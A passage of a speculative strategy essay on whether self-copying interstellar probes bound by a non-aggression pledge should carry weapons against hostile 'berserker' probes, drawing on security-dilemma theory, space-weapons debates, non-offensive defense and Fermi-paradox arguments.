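Going unarmed has clear advantages in dealing with rivals. If the pledge fails, the seed would have to build lasers or projectiles in its factory before it could use them. An unarmed seed also cannot shoot down a rival's survey probe by mistake. When an unidentified machine approaches, the seed can move away without having to identify it. A rival also has less reason to strike first at a line of probes so scattered that some copies would survive.

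Hiding undoes part of this, because a seed's hidden spare copies could be mistaken for weapons. In Millidge's account, attackers keep their projectiles cold and dark and make them weave as they approach. The spare copies would also be cold, dark and unpredictable. Wiblin's cautious defender keeps its retaliatory force invisible, so a rival that finds one silent object on an odd orbit may suspect a hidden arsenal, and it cannot know how many other objects it has missed. Wiblin advises defenders to track anything unusual and probably destroy it, which would include a spare copy.

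Fast escape craft look even more threatening. A 50-tonne probe at 0.9 of light speed, roughly the size and speed Millidge has in mind, carries as much kinetic energy as 1.4 million one-megaton bombs release. Until it starts to brake, anyone in its path has to treat it as a weapon or trust the pledge. Slower copies are less frightening, but a rival may still see their spread as competition for empty systems.

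If the seed told the rival where its reserves are, a berserker could learn their positions by intercepting the message or capturing the rival's records. Giving only the number of reserves is safer, but the rival can't check it. The seed might do better to hide only a few dozen copies, enough to survive ordinary accidents, and keep everything else on announced orbits wherever a rival is watching. The rival would still have to accept the risk that any hidden copy could grow into a factory.

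## The case that weapons destroy trust in the pledge

A rival ten light-years away can see what a seed builds, but not the rule that governs how the seed will use it. Hidden spare copies already give the rival grounds for suspicion, and weapons would give it more, because most equipment that can destroy a berserker can also destroy a habitat. Opponents of arming expect a rival that sees such equipment to stop relying on the pledge, arm itself, and perhaps strike first. How likely this is depends on two variables that Jervis (1978) analyzed for states in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*.

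### Two variables and four worlds

Jervis's first variable is the offense-defense balance, which has two parts. The first is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces that could attack. This mainly affects arms races. The second is whether a state with a given set of forces does better to attack or to wait to be attacked, which affects what happens in a crisis.

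Whether an arms buildup levels off depends on how much defense is needed to offset each unit of attack, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the seed adds 100 units of lasers against berserkers, and these lasers could also hit the rival. If each unit of attack takes half a unit of defense to offset, the rival can restore its safety with 50 units. The seed treats those 50 as a threat and adds 25, and the additions keep shrinking until the two sides have added about 200 units in total. If each unit of attack takes 1.25 units of defense to offset, the rival needs 125 units, the seed responds with 156, and the additions never stop growing.

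The second variable is distinguishability, or whether the weapons and policies that protect a state also let it attack. If they don't, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, and an aggressor reveals itself when it starts buying weapons useful for attack. States can also agree to ban those weapons. Jervis combines the two variables into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
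|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive arms** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors and are tempted to strike first | A security dilemma, but a milder one: states can react slowly and may find policies that keep both safe |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; aggressors give warning | Doubly stable |

Beliefs matter as much as technology. Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world because its leaders believed attack had a big advantage. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong. He argues that if they had understood the weapons they already owned, they would have been in the doubly stable world. A rival's behavior will likewise depend on what it believes about war between stars, which it may never have seen.

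An armed seed belongs in the upper row, since much of its equipment would serve for attack as well as defense. The column depends partly on the rival. Between neighbouring stars, Millidge gives the defender only a small advantage, and only if it has scattered its people and keeps them moving. A rival that lives on one or two planets lacks that protection. *Colder War* lists the conditions that made a first strike so compelling early in the Cold War: attacks could come from many places at once, were devastating, could not be stopped, and gave too little warning for a response. A set of large lasers would meet all four against a planet, if the beams could reach that far.

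Jervis draws a similar contrast between Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, as an island, could wait until an adversary's intentions were clear. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere in other states' affairs. Likewise, the same laser might hardly trouble a rival scattered through space but push one confined to a planet into attacking.

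Some arms races, however, have causes other than misunderstanding. Gavin, in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, recalls being surprised to realise that Jervis himself had come to think the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. A rival may want the seed's territory whether or not the seed is armed, and leaving off weapons would not remove that motive.

### What the equipment could do to a rival

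Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in disarmament talks between the world wars, said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks the two can sometimes be distinguished, since a fortress cannot occupy enemy land. Little of what would help a seed against berserkers is as clearly defensive as a fortress.

Lasers are the clearest example of dual use. Millidge notes that the equipment for an intergalactic laser is similar to what a civilization would build to send power around its own galaxy, so it is no obvious sign of hostile intent. This doesn't help the seed much, because a seed planning an attack could give the same innocent explanation. Large lasers are also among the best defenses against relativistic projectiles, since the defender only has to push a projectile slightly off course. The same installation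 could therefore transmit power, deflect projectiles and attack others. Limits on its size and focus might reduce the overlap between these uses.

Interceptors can threaten a rival too, although they look more innocent because they wait for a target to come to them. One that can catch a dodging berserker probe can also catch a rival's survey craft. Townsend (2020) points out in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma* that on Earth, a system built to destroy ballistic missiles can easily strike satellites in low orbit. Short-range interceptors could not reach a rival ten light-years away, but they could protect a seed that attacked it by other means. Jervis gives the example of Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973, which would have been impossible without air defenses covering the battlefield. If the rival relies on its ability to strike back, a seed that can shoot down the counterattack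 is more dangerous than one that can't.

Sensors may alarm a rival more than lasers do if the rival keeps its retaliatory forces hidden, even though sensors destroy nothing and the case for arming gives them priority over lasers. Jervis uses nuclear submarines to explain why. Missiles launched from submarines are not the main threat to other submarines, so each side can build them without endangering the other's ability to retaliate. The danger comes from equipment that finds submarines. Similarly, a telescope array that can detect a cold berserker probe on an odd orbit could also find the rival's cold reserves.

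Millidge calculates that an array would have to be about 100 times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun to make out a one-kilometre region in Andromeda. By the same scaling, an array 60,000 kilometres across, about five times the width of the Earth, could make out a region of that size from ten light-years away. A seed might use such an array to watch neighbouring stars for berserkers, but it could also use it to map a rival's habitats.

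A fixed arsenal falls behind an enemy that keeps doubling, so the seed might also build defenders that copy themselves. Jervis's discussion of guerrillas suggests that a rival would see these defenders as a threat. He counts guerrillas as defensive to the extent that they need the support of local people, who usually help them only against an invader. If guerrillas could fight just as well abroad, and each took ten soldiers to defeat, he argues, the security dilemma would be especially strong. Self-copying defenders could operate abroad because they need only raw material and energy, which they can also find in the rival's system.

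The probes also leave the rival little time to decide. If they double in number every ten years, a rival ten light-years away sees only half as many as there are. Ships it sent at once, at a tenth of light speed, would arrive to find about 2,000 times as many probes as it had seen.

Even a sincere seed might want forces that can reach other stars. Jervis observes that peaceful states buy offensive weapons when defense is too expensive, when they may have to retake lost territory, when an enemy will stop only if it loses ground, or when they have promised to protect someone else. A berserker never makes peace, so a seed that only guards its own system may have to guard it forever. To end the threat, it would need a force that could reach the berserker's star and destroy everything there, and that force could also destroy a rival.

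The quantity of arms can be as alarming as the kind. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defense. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for anyone to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more arms. His suspicion was justified, but Jervis warns that such inferences can be wrong, particularly because states underestimate how threatening they look to others. A seed preparing for a berserker of unknown size has no obvious point to stop arming, so even honest preparations could look excessive.

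### Weapons that outlast their makers' intentions

A rival that believes in the seed's good intentions today may have to live beside its weapons for thousands of years. Jervis points out that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors to feel the same. Even if the Soviet Union trusted the American government of the day not to use new nuclear options for expansion, he wrote, it had no guarantee about later ones. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes such uncertainty as impossible to eliminate.

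The pledge is meant to do what governments cannot, which is to build the commitment into every successor. Copying errors could defeat it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every seed makes one copy of itself per generation, and that one copy in a million is made without the pledge. After 23 generations there would be about eight million seeds. On average, about a hundred would lack the pledge, most of them because they inherited the fault. Better copying would reduce the number, and Millidge assumes that an advanced civilization would have error correction everywhere. But a rival can't check millions of copies, and one armed neighbour without the pledge may be enough to destroy that rival.

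Capture is a danger even if the copying is perfect. A berserker or a third civilization that overruns a seed's base could take its weapons without the rule that restrained their use. It might also take the seed's maps of the rival's habitats.

Copies of the probe could also keep the pledge's exact wording but interpret it differently. The rival's safety depends on whether some distant copy classifies it as a civilization or as a berserker. A wary seed might mistake a machine civilization for a berserker if it expands quickly and answers no signals. The meaning of "attack" could change too. According to a history that Jervis quotes, the French government in 1799 wanted only to preserve its earlier gains but believed it had to take the offensive to do so. A seed that reasoned the same way could call its own first strike defensive.

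### The dispute over weapons in Earth orbit

Military powers on Earth have spent decades judging each other's equipment in orbit, where they can sometimes inspect it at close range. Strategists still disagree about whether attackers have the advantage there.

*Offensive Dominance in Space*, a 2024 article by Goodman, a major in the US Space Force, argues that attackers increasingly have the advantage in space, for three reasons. First, attack is cheap. Replacing the 24 satellites that GPS needs with the latest model would cost about $11.9 billion, while experimenters jammed a drone's GPS reception at close range with a $420 radio. In 2008 the United States spent $40 million to $60 million to destroy a satellite worth hundreds of millions. Second, cheaper launches, and eventually refuelling in orbit, make it easier to move weapons into position. Third, better tracking leaves satellites fewer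 places to hide. The GPS comparison overstates the attacker's advantage, however, because a jammer affects only one region and the satellites serve the whole world.

Townsend, a US Army officer, thinks the belief in offense dominance is a mistake that makes the security dilemma worse. His earlier article in *Space* (Townsend 2018) described how the belief shapes military doctrine, which determines what the armed forces buy, and how those purchases reinforce the belief. He accepts that a single satellite is nearly impossible to defend, which gives attack a strong advantage against it. But countries mainly use satellites to collect and transmit information, and if one fails, others can often take over. Neither side therefore has a strong advantage when the target is a large constellation, and defense has a slight advantage when the target is a country's entire use of space. In 2020 he judged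 that the overall balance was roughly neutral but slightly favored attack, and that new constellations would tip it toward defense.

Part of this dispute is about what "offense-dominant" means. Goodman applies the term to an environment where attack is easier than usual, even if defense is still easier than attack. The two could therefore agree on many of the facts and still disagree about whether an environment is offense-dominant.

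Townsend's reasoning is more comforting for a seed's line than for its rival. If the line loses one seed, others can continue its work, just as satellites in a constellation can replace each other. The rival is more like the single satellite in what it stands to lose, because if a laser destroys one of its habitats, no other habitat can replace the people who lived there.

Both men see a problem with craft that can repair or move satellites. Goodman quotes a colleague who said that anyone able to tighten a screw on his own satellite "can loosen a screw on yours". In 2021 a Chinese satellite, SJ-21, towed a dead Chinese satellite to a disposal orbit, and the head of US Space Command later listed it among the capabilities that worried him. China and Russia have similar worries about the X-37B, an American space plane. A speaker at *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?*, a panel held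 by the Washington research institute CSIS, noted that both the United States and China now have space planes.

Inspection doesn't settle such doubts. Townsend notes that a satellite can look right for its stated purpose and still have weapons inside. In 2014 an object thought to be debris from a Russian launch began to manoeuvre. If governments that can photograph each other's satellites distrust a tow craft, a rival light-years away is unlikely to consider a battery of lasers harmless.

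Yet neither Goodman nor Townsend advises a careful power to go unarmed. Both favour investing in defense, and Goodman warns that disarming is dangerous where attack has the advantage. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that a state can reveal peaceful motives without endangering itself only when observers can tell offense from defense and neither has the advantage. Townsend thinks Earth orbit roughly meets these conditions. An armed seed does not meet them, because its equipment is too ambiguous for observers to tell offense from defense.

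### What an unarmed factory can do

Leaving off weapons may earn the seed little trust, because the factory that makes more seeds can also make lasers. The rival therefore has to consider the seed's latent capability, meaning the weapons it could build quickly with its existing industry.

Townsend is less worried about latent capability in Earth orbit. He argues that civilian craft make poor weapons, just as airliners make poor bombers, and that developing good weapons from the same technology takes time and experience. A country that launched more repair satellites than it could justify economically would also reveal its intentions. These points are less reassuring for a seed, because its factory can make anything for which it has instructions and materials. The seed can also store weapon designs in its memory, where telescopes won't find them.

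One way to measure what disarming achieves is by how much warning it gives the rival. Suppose an unarmed seed needs *T* years to build a weapon, and a rival ten light-years away can see the work from the start. Light from the start of construction takes ten years to reach the rival, but so does a laser beam fired as soon as the weapon is finished, so the rival gets *T* years of warning. Slower weapons give more warning because they take longer to arrive.

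| Attack from ten light-years | Warning from an armed seed | Warning from an unarmed seed |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | None | *T* years |
| Projectile at 0.9 of light speed | 1.1 years | *T* + 1.1 years |
| Ship at a tenth of light speed | 90 years | *T* + 90 years |

Disarming gives the rival only as much warning as the seed would need to build a weapon, and that time shrinks as the seed grows. If a weapon would take a new factory 100 years to build, and the factory doubles its output every ten years, it could build the weapon in about three years at age 50 and in about five weeks at age 100. The rival must also recognise what it sees. Jervis says that states get warning only when an aggressor cannot disguise its purchases, and a seed could hide a weapons plant among its ordinary industry.

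The rival could use the warning to scatter its people or to stop the weapon. Stopping it would take at least 20 years, because the news takes ten years to arrive and the rival's own beam takes another ten to reach the seed. On the figures above, the seed can build the weapon in less than 20 years once its factory is about 23 years old. From then on, a rival determined to prevent the weapon would have to strike before construction began, while the seed was still unarmed. Latent capability therefore weakens the case for disarming, but it also means a growing seed may provoke an attack with or without weapons.

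Disarming still has some value. An armed seed that loses its pledge may look exactly as it did before, but if an unarmed seed loses its pledge or an enemy captures it, somebody must visibly build weapons before it can attack. Five weeks of warning might be enough to launch a counterattack, though not to evacuate a planet.

The time a seed needs to build weapons reassures its rivals but also leaves it exposed to berserkers. A young seed that needs decades to build its first laser gives its neighbours the most warning, but a berserker could arrive and multiply before the laser is ready. An old seed could arm itself in weeks, so it has less need to keep weapons ready, but its neighbours also gain little if it stays unarmed.

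## The case for weapons that can only defend

If a seed's neighbours learn little from seeing that it has no weapons, they may learn more from which weapons it builds. The middle position would give a seed weapons that can destroy a berserker in its own system but can't harm anyone at another star. Strategists in Cold War Europe proposed something similar for armies and called it non-offensive defense. They wanted forces strong enough to hold their own ground but structured so that they couldn't invade.

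### Armies that could not invade

NATO planned to meet a massive attack by the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, with mobile forces close to the border between the two Germanys. Tanks that could repel an invader could also advance into East Germany. Huber and Linnenkamp say the search for an alternative began in the mid-1970s. Defense.info's *A Forward-Pause Defense for Europe* describes an earlier American alternative, the Stanford Research Institute's "receptive defenses", which would destroy only enemy forces that came to them.

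Horst Afheldt, the German researcher who did most to develop the idea, took two rules from the theory of nuclear deterrence. An army should pose no threat that gives its adversary a reason to strike first, and it should offer no target worth striking. He therefore wanted very small units spread evenly across the country. The SAS study group added a few mobile armoured units to this kind of network. It compared them to spiders in a web because they would depend on the network so heavily that they could move fast inside it but hardly at all outside it. Other designs relied on fixed obstacles and automated fire along the border, or left out something an invader needs, such as equipment for crossing rivers.

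These strategists did not claim that any weapon is defensive in itself. An anti-tank missile can protect an invading column as well as a village. They asked instead what a whole force could do, and they wanted each side's defense to be stronger than the other side's offense:

*D*(A) > *O*(B) and *D*(B) > *O*(A).

Science for Peace credits the Danish researcher Anders Boserup with the point that stability has little to do with parity. Two armies that each have 100 units of offense and 100 of defense are equal, but a surprise attack might still succeed. If each has 40 units of offense and 120 of defense, neither can expect to win by attacking.

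Military critics doubted that such forces could stop an invasion. Huber and Linnenkamp accepted that static defenses could in theory work in a battle between battalions, but they thought replacing the mobile units across all of Central Europe would take too many static ones. An attacker can concentrate on one stretch of front, and fixed posts elsewhere can't come to help. An army that cannot counterattack may also be unable to retake lost land, and it leaves the enemy a safe territory from which to attack again. *Nonoffensive defense is overrated*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by an author at the US National Defense University, also criticized the idea. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took up nonoffensive defense in the late 1980s, but the Eastern bloc collapsed before any war could test it.

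### Drexler's constrained weapons

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes a version of this idea for great powers that have advanced AI. AI systems would design "precisely constrained weapon systems" and the means to verify them, so each side could rely on what the other's weapons can do without trusting its intentions. In an earlier passage, which Butler (2001) quoted on a mailing list, Drexler proposed "active shields" that would use AI and self-replicating machines to multiply a defender's advantages.

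Drexler argues in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) that the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" is misleading because it assumes that both sides deploy weapons on about the same scale. A defender that builds enough interceptors can win even if each one is a poor match for the missile it faces. Greater numbers help a seed against the first few berserkers to arrive, but not once the berserkers have multiplied.

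None of these essays describes a particular weapon. Drexler is also writing about powers that share a planet and can negotiate what each reveals to the other. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists methods such as automatic redaction and time-limited access, which would let inspectors confirm one fact without learning others. Such inspections are impractical between stars, so a seed's weapons have to be limited in ways that a distant telescope can check.

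### Interceptors, fixed sites and launchers

An interceptor's fuel limits how far it can go. Suppose it can change its speed by 5 kilometres per second. A craft on an orbit like the Earth's needs a change of about 12 kilometres per second to escape a star like the Sun, so the interceptor would normally stay in the system. If a close pass by a giant planet threw it out at 12 kilometres per second, it would take 100,000 years to travel four light-years. Within the system, it covers about 430,000 kilometres a day. The seed would therefore need launch sites within a few days' flight of every body that a berserker might mine, an arrangement much like Afheldt's network.

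Fixed sites reassure a distant rival because they can't travel to its system. But they are easy to hit, since anyone who knows an asteroid's orbit can aim at it from another star. This is why Millidge's defender keeps moving. A berserker that has just landed has no weapon with that range, but a hostile rival might. Using many small sites would follow Afheldt's second rule, because no single site would be worth much to an attacker.

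The ban on relativistic launchers is harder to apply because the seed needs some way to send its copies to other stars. It could give up probes that fly at 90% of light speed and keep engines that reach 10%. Even a probe at the lower speed could do enormous damage, but a rival ten light-years away would have 90 years of warning instead of about one. However, the seed's line would spread more slowly and couldn't flee to distant galaxies.

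### How far a laser can reach

A laser beam widens as it travels, and a wider mirror keeps it narrower. If the light has wavelength λ and the mirror has diameter *D*, called its aperture, the radius of the spot at distance *L* is about

*r* = 1.22 λ*L*/*D*.

Millidge treats a light-hour or more as a moderate distance for shooting at projectiles that dodge. Suppose a seed wants a spot 10 metres in radius at one light-hour, using infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre. It needs an aperture of

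*D* = 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ m × 1.08 × 10¹² m / 10 m ≈ 130 km.

With a gigawatt of power, the spot would be about 2,000 times as bright as sunlight at the Earth, enough to melt steel. Four light-years away, the same beam would be 350 kilometres in radius and about 1.2 billion times fainter, adding less than a hundred-thousandth to the sunlight on an Earth-like planet.

More power could compensate for a limited aperture, so the seed must limit both. To melt steel at four light-years with this mirror, the laser would need about seven times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Power on that scale is hard to hide because it produces so much waste heat.

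A new seed could not build a mirror 130 kilometres wide, and a laser with a shorter range would worry its neighbours less.

| Range at which the spot is 10 m in radius | Aperture | Spot radius at 4 light-years | Loss of brightness at 4 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million km | 120 m | 380,000 km | 10¹⁵ times |
| 1 light-minute | 2.2 km | 21,000 km | 4 × 10¹² times |
| 1 light-hour | 130 km | 350 km | 10⁹ times |

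The same formula gives the size of telescope a rival would need to see the mirror. Making out a 130-kilometre mirror from four light-years away takes an array of telescopes about 350 kilometres across. A 120-metre mirror would require an array about 380,000 kilometres across, but a mirror that small is much less dangerous. The most dangerous mirrors are therefore the easiest to see, provided the rival searches the whole system and the seed doesn't disguise them.

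Shorter wavelengths weaken the limit on mirror width. At a wavelength of 0.1 micrometres, a 13-kilometre mirror focuses as tightly as a 130-kilometre mirror does at 1 micrometre. The seed would therefore have to limit the ratio of aperture to wavelength, but a rival can't tell from a mirror's width how short a wavelength it could handle.

Attacks between galaxies need far larger structures than Millidge suggests. He thinks apertures thousands of kilometres across could focus a beam on a region a few hundred kilometres wide in Andromeda. For a spot 300 kilometres in radius at 2.5 million light-years, the formula gives an aperture of about 0.64 times the Earth-Sun distance. A 3,000-kilometre mirror would produce a spot almost 10 million kilometres in radius. Millidge's estimate for telescopes is much closer to the formula's result.

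The web critique *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* points out this mistake but overcorrects. It puts the required aperture at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, which would give a spot only 30 to 300 metres in radius. The correct aperture is smaller but still almost as wide as Mercury's orbit, and a seed with short-range lasers would have nothing close to that size.

### Linking many small lasers

A seed could keep every mirror small and still build a long-range weapon by making many lasers fire in step. If *N* identical lasers reach a target with their waves aligned, the brightest part of the spot is *N*² times as bright as with one laser. Without this alignment it is only *N* times as bright. In general, the peak brightness at distance *L* is

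*I* = *PA*/(λ²*L*²),

where *P* is the lasers' total power and *A* is the total area of their mirrors. Moving the lasers further apart makes the central spot narrower but no brighter, since more of the light then misses it. An effective limit must therefore cover the combined power and mirror area of all the lasers in the system.

Brightness falls with the square of distance, so *N* linked lasers can do the same damage as a single laser at *N* times the range. To melt steel at four light-years, a seed would need about 35,000 lasers with a range of one light-hour, or about 38 million with a range of a million kilometres. The shorter-range design gives a much larger margin of safety for the same number of weapons.

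The web critique objects that Millidge's galaxy-wide arrays cannot be synchronised faster than light can cross them. This delay is a serious problem for an array that has to react to a moving projectile, but it would hardly hinder a seed attacking a planet at another star. Light crosses an array as wide as the Earth's orbit in about 17 minutes, and the planet's position can be predicted much further ahead than that.

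The seed could tune its lasers to slightly different wavelengths so that their waves don't stay aligned. The lasers would still work against a nearby berserker because each can fire on its own. If the seed test-fired them at a reflective target, a rival might be able to check the wavelengths from the scattered light. But the seed could retune the lasers later, and the rival might not notice until the seed fired them.

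### A neighbour in the same system

Limiting a weapon's range does not protect a rival that lives in the seed's own system. A laser that can hit every asteroid a berserker might mine can also hit every habitat nearby. Supporters of non-offensive defense faced the same problem with large countries. A country the size of Russia needs forces that can travel long distances to defend its own territory, and those forces can also invade a small neighbour.

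The pledge lowers this risk because it limits the seed to lifeless systems, but a rival could still arrive later. One European proposal was to divide a joint force so that no member could use its part alone. For example, one country might supply aircraft carriers and another the aircraft. Similarly, a seed could operate the lasers while its neighbour ran the sensors that aim them. Each would depend on the other when a berserker landed, so a hostile neighbour could let the berserker destroy the seed by withholding the aiming data.

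### How quickly a defense could become an attack

Drexler expects that much of the technology and industry built for an arms race could be turned to defense, which he counts as an advantage because the investment would not be wasted. The same overlap would also make it easier for a seed to turn its defensive technology and industry to offense.

Suppose the seed has 1,000 lasers and its stock doubles every ten years. If each laser has a range of a million kilometres, the seed would need about 150 years to build up to the 38 million required to threaten a rival four light-years away. With a range of one light-hour, 35,000 lasers would be enough, and reaching that number would take only about 50 years. Each tenfold cut in design range adds about 33 years. The final buildup would also be easy to notice, because 38 million one-gigawatt lasers would use around 2,000 times as much power as humanity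 does now.

These times assume that the seed builds lasers no faster than its industry grows. A mature seed with a large civilian industry could switch production to lasers and finish much sooner. A defensive arsenal is therefore most reassuring in the first few centuries. Even then, a rival would have less warning than if the seed were unarmed, because the seed already has working lasers and experience in using them. The limits would also have to cover any lasers the seed uses to send power between its settlements, which would make the civilization less efficient.

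### Giving up the second strike

A second strike, the ability to retaliate after surviving a first attack, is meant to deter. Millidge advises defenders to keep one so that they can inflict heavy losses on an attacker even after a surprise bombardment. Retaliation can't deter a berserker, so if berserkers are the only reason to arm, the seed doesn't need interstellar missiles, relativistic launchers or hidden reserves of weapons, which are also what a rival has most reason to fear.

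A long-range weapon could still destroy the place a berserker's probes come from. Without one, the berserker has the kind of sanctuary that critics of non-offensive defense warned about. But a ship would reach another star too late to stop a berserker that keeps doubling, so the seed gives up little by going without one.

Being unable to retaliate is a greater disadvantage against rivals. Suppose a rival values the seed's system at 100 units and loses 20 units by attacking. If the seed can't retaliate, the attack is worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above 20 percent. If the seed were certain to inflict a further loss of 50 units, the chance would have to be above 70 percent. To deter the rival, a seed that can't retaliate must therefore be able to defeat at least 80 percent of attacks, compared with 30 percent for one that is certain to retaliate in this way.

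A seed that cannot retaliate after an attack does better against a rival that mainly fears it than against one that wants its territory. Townsend draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser, who separates states that seek only security from "greedy" ones that also want wealth, territory or prestige. Under Glaser's theory, a state facing a greedy rival should arm to deter it when attack has the advantage.

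The pledge may already rule out retaliation. On a strict reading, it forbids striking a rival's home worlds once the rival's attack is over, because that strike would itself be an attack on a civilization and would kill many who had no part in the decision. Only rivals that doubt the pledge would then have reason to fear the seed's launchers. The makers could add an exception for retaliation, but other civilizations would then have to trust every copy to identify its attacker correctly.

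Peace Magazine's *Lessons from Munich and Sarajevo* argues that threats of retaliation may deter deliberate aggression but fail to prevent wars that begin by accident or miscalculation. If a relativistic projectile destroyed one of the seed's settlements, the seed might not know who had launched it. A seed with a second-strike capability could then destroy an innocent rival, whereas one without it could only repair the damage and watch for the next projectile.

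Some supporters of non-offensive defense thought a country could deter a nuclear attack without any finished weapons, as long as its enemies knew it could build them. A seed's scattered copies might deter an attack in a similar way, because an attacker that missed a few could not be sure they would never build launchers. This deterrent requires no visible arsenal, but it works only if the rival doubts that the surviving copies will keep the pledge.

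## Whether berserkers are likely to exist

Weapons add mass to a probe and make others trust it less, even if it never meets a berserker, so how much it should sacrifice to carry them depends on how likely it is to meet one. People make three claims that are easy to confuse: that berserkers explain why we see no signs of alien civilizations, that some berserkers exist somewhere in the universe, and that someone, perhaps our own descendants, will make them later. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, but a probe could still meet a berserker even if that claim is false.

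### A silent sky and a living Earth

Berserkers could explain the silence without every civilization behaving alike. Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, reports that Brin found only two hypotheses that had this advantage and also fitted the observations, one of which was deadly probes. Ćirković prefers to explain the silence by gamma-ray bursts or similar disasters that set life back across much of the galaxy at once, because astronomers have a better idea of how these would work.

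*Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster by Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), applied game theory to the deadly probes scenario. Any version of the scenario must also explain why we are alive. If hunters silenced everyone else, we might have survived because they are bad at hunting, because the Earth is in an unusual place, or because they are still on their way.

Bad hunters would have missed other civilizations too. Suppose 1,000 civilizations have arisen in the galaxy and the hunters had a 1 percent chance of missing each one. They would have missed about ten on average, and the chance that they missed none is about one in 23,000. Each civilization they missed would have had plenty of time to launch probes, and according to Tipler's argument, a single launch is enough to fill the galaxy.

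An unusual location is harder to rule out. Ćirković allows that malfunctioning probes could leave pockets of the galaxy untouched, and we may live in one. But a pocket would also shelter neighbouring civilizations, so it must be small or contain few of them. This is the most worrying of the three possibilities for a seed, because its copies would soon leave the pocket.

The remaining possibility is that hunters exist but haven't arrived yet. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* notes that alien probes could be thousands or millions of years away. A toy model with assumed figures can show whether hunters that take so long to arrive could have kept the galaxy silent.

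### How fast the hunters would have to be

In the model, a civilization becomes detectable, for example through its radio signals, and some time later launches probes of its own. The delay follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. The median is 200 years and the spread, σ, is 0.25, so about two-thirds of civilizations take between 156 and 257 years. If hunters destroy each civilization *T* years after it becomes detectable, the fraction that launches in time is

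*F*(*T*) = Φ(ln(*T*/200) / 0.25),

where Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The chance that at least one of *N* civilizations escapes is

1 − (1 − *F*(*T*))^*N*.

For hunters that take 100 years, *F* is about 0.0028, so a single civilization has less than a 0.3 percent chance of escaping. But with 1,000 civilizations, the chance that all of them fail is about 6 percent, so the chance that at least one escapes is about 94 percent. The same formula gives the other figures in this table.

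| Years until the hunters strike | Chance that one civilization escapes | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | At least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.004% | 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 100 | 0.28% | 3% | 24% | 94% |
| 150 | 12% | 74% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To keep 1,000 civilizations silent, berserkers would have to strike each one within about 75 years of its first strong radio signals. Humanity has been sending such signals for roughly a century, so berserkers fast enough to explain the silence should have reached us already. Slower ones would probably have let another civilization escape. Responding quickly would also take many berserkers, since one flying at a tenth of light speed must start within about nine light-years to receive a signal and arrive within 100 years of its transmission.

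This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed delay. If the median were 1,000 years, with the same spread, hunters that took 375 years would have a 96 percent chance of containing all 1,000 civilizations, and we would have almost three centuries left. A wider spread would make containment less likely. With the median at 200 years and σ at 0.5, about 2.5 percent of civilizations would escape even from hunters that strike after 75 years, so at least one of the 1,000 would almost certainly escape. Nobody knows the median or the spread, because no civilization that we know of has launched a self-replicating probe.

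The conclusion also changes if intelligence is rare, as the table shows. With only ten civilizations, hunters that take 100 years would have a 97 percent chance of catching them all. Slow hunters could then explain the silence and still be on their way to us. But if intelligence is that rare, it might easily be a little rarer, and then the galaxy would be silent even without hunters.

An escape might also go unnoticed. A civilization that knew about the berserkers would have good reason to spread quietly. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that machine civilizations may expand in ways that are hard for astronomers to recognise. If so, many civilizations could have escaped without breaking the silence, but berserkers would also no longer be needed to explain it.

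Berserkers should be visible too, unless they are very restrained. Chen and colleagues conclude that predatory probes cannot explain the silent sky, because even if the predators exterminated every other kind of probe, the galaxy would still be full of predators. Locusts would leave dismantled planets behind, and astronomers have found none. A small hunter that stays cold until it detects a radio signal would be much harder to see, so the silence is better evidence against locusts than against hunters.

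### Only survivors can ask

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, explain why life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years is weaker evidence that berserkers are rare than it seems. No species can observe its own extinction, so anyone considering the evidence lives somewhere that has been spared. Even if something sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the survivors would look back on a long and peaceful history. The paper's list of possible catastrophes includes a "hostile space-colonizing robot race".

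They tried to avoid the problem by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes destroy regions of space at a constant rate, with an average wait of τ, a region survives until time *t* with probability *e*^(−*t*/τ). When τ is short, few regions last long enough to form planets late, so most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier than ours. They compared this prediction with estimates of when habitable planets formed and concluded with 99.9 percent confidence that τ is more than 1.1 billion years.

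In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out a mistake. A planet needs to survive only from its formation until observers evolve, which took 4.6 billion years on Earth. Its chance of doing so is *e*^(−4.6/τ), with τ in billions of years, whether it formed early or late. Frequent catastrophes would reduce the number of observers on old and young planets by the same factor, so we can't infer τ from when the Earth formed. The original argument works only if the danger can ruin a place before a planet forms there. Kent thought hostile robots were more likely to colonise finished planets than to wait aeons in case a new one formed.

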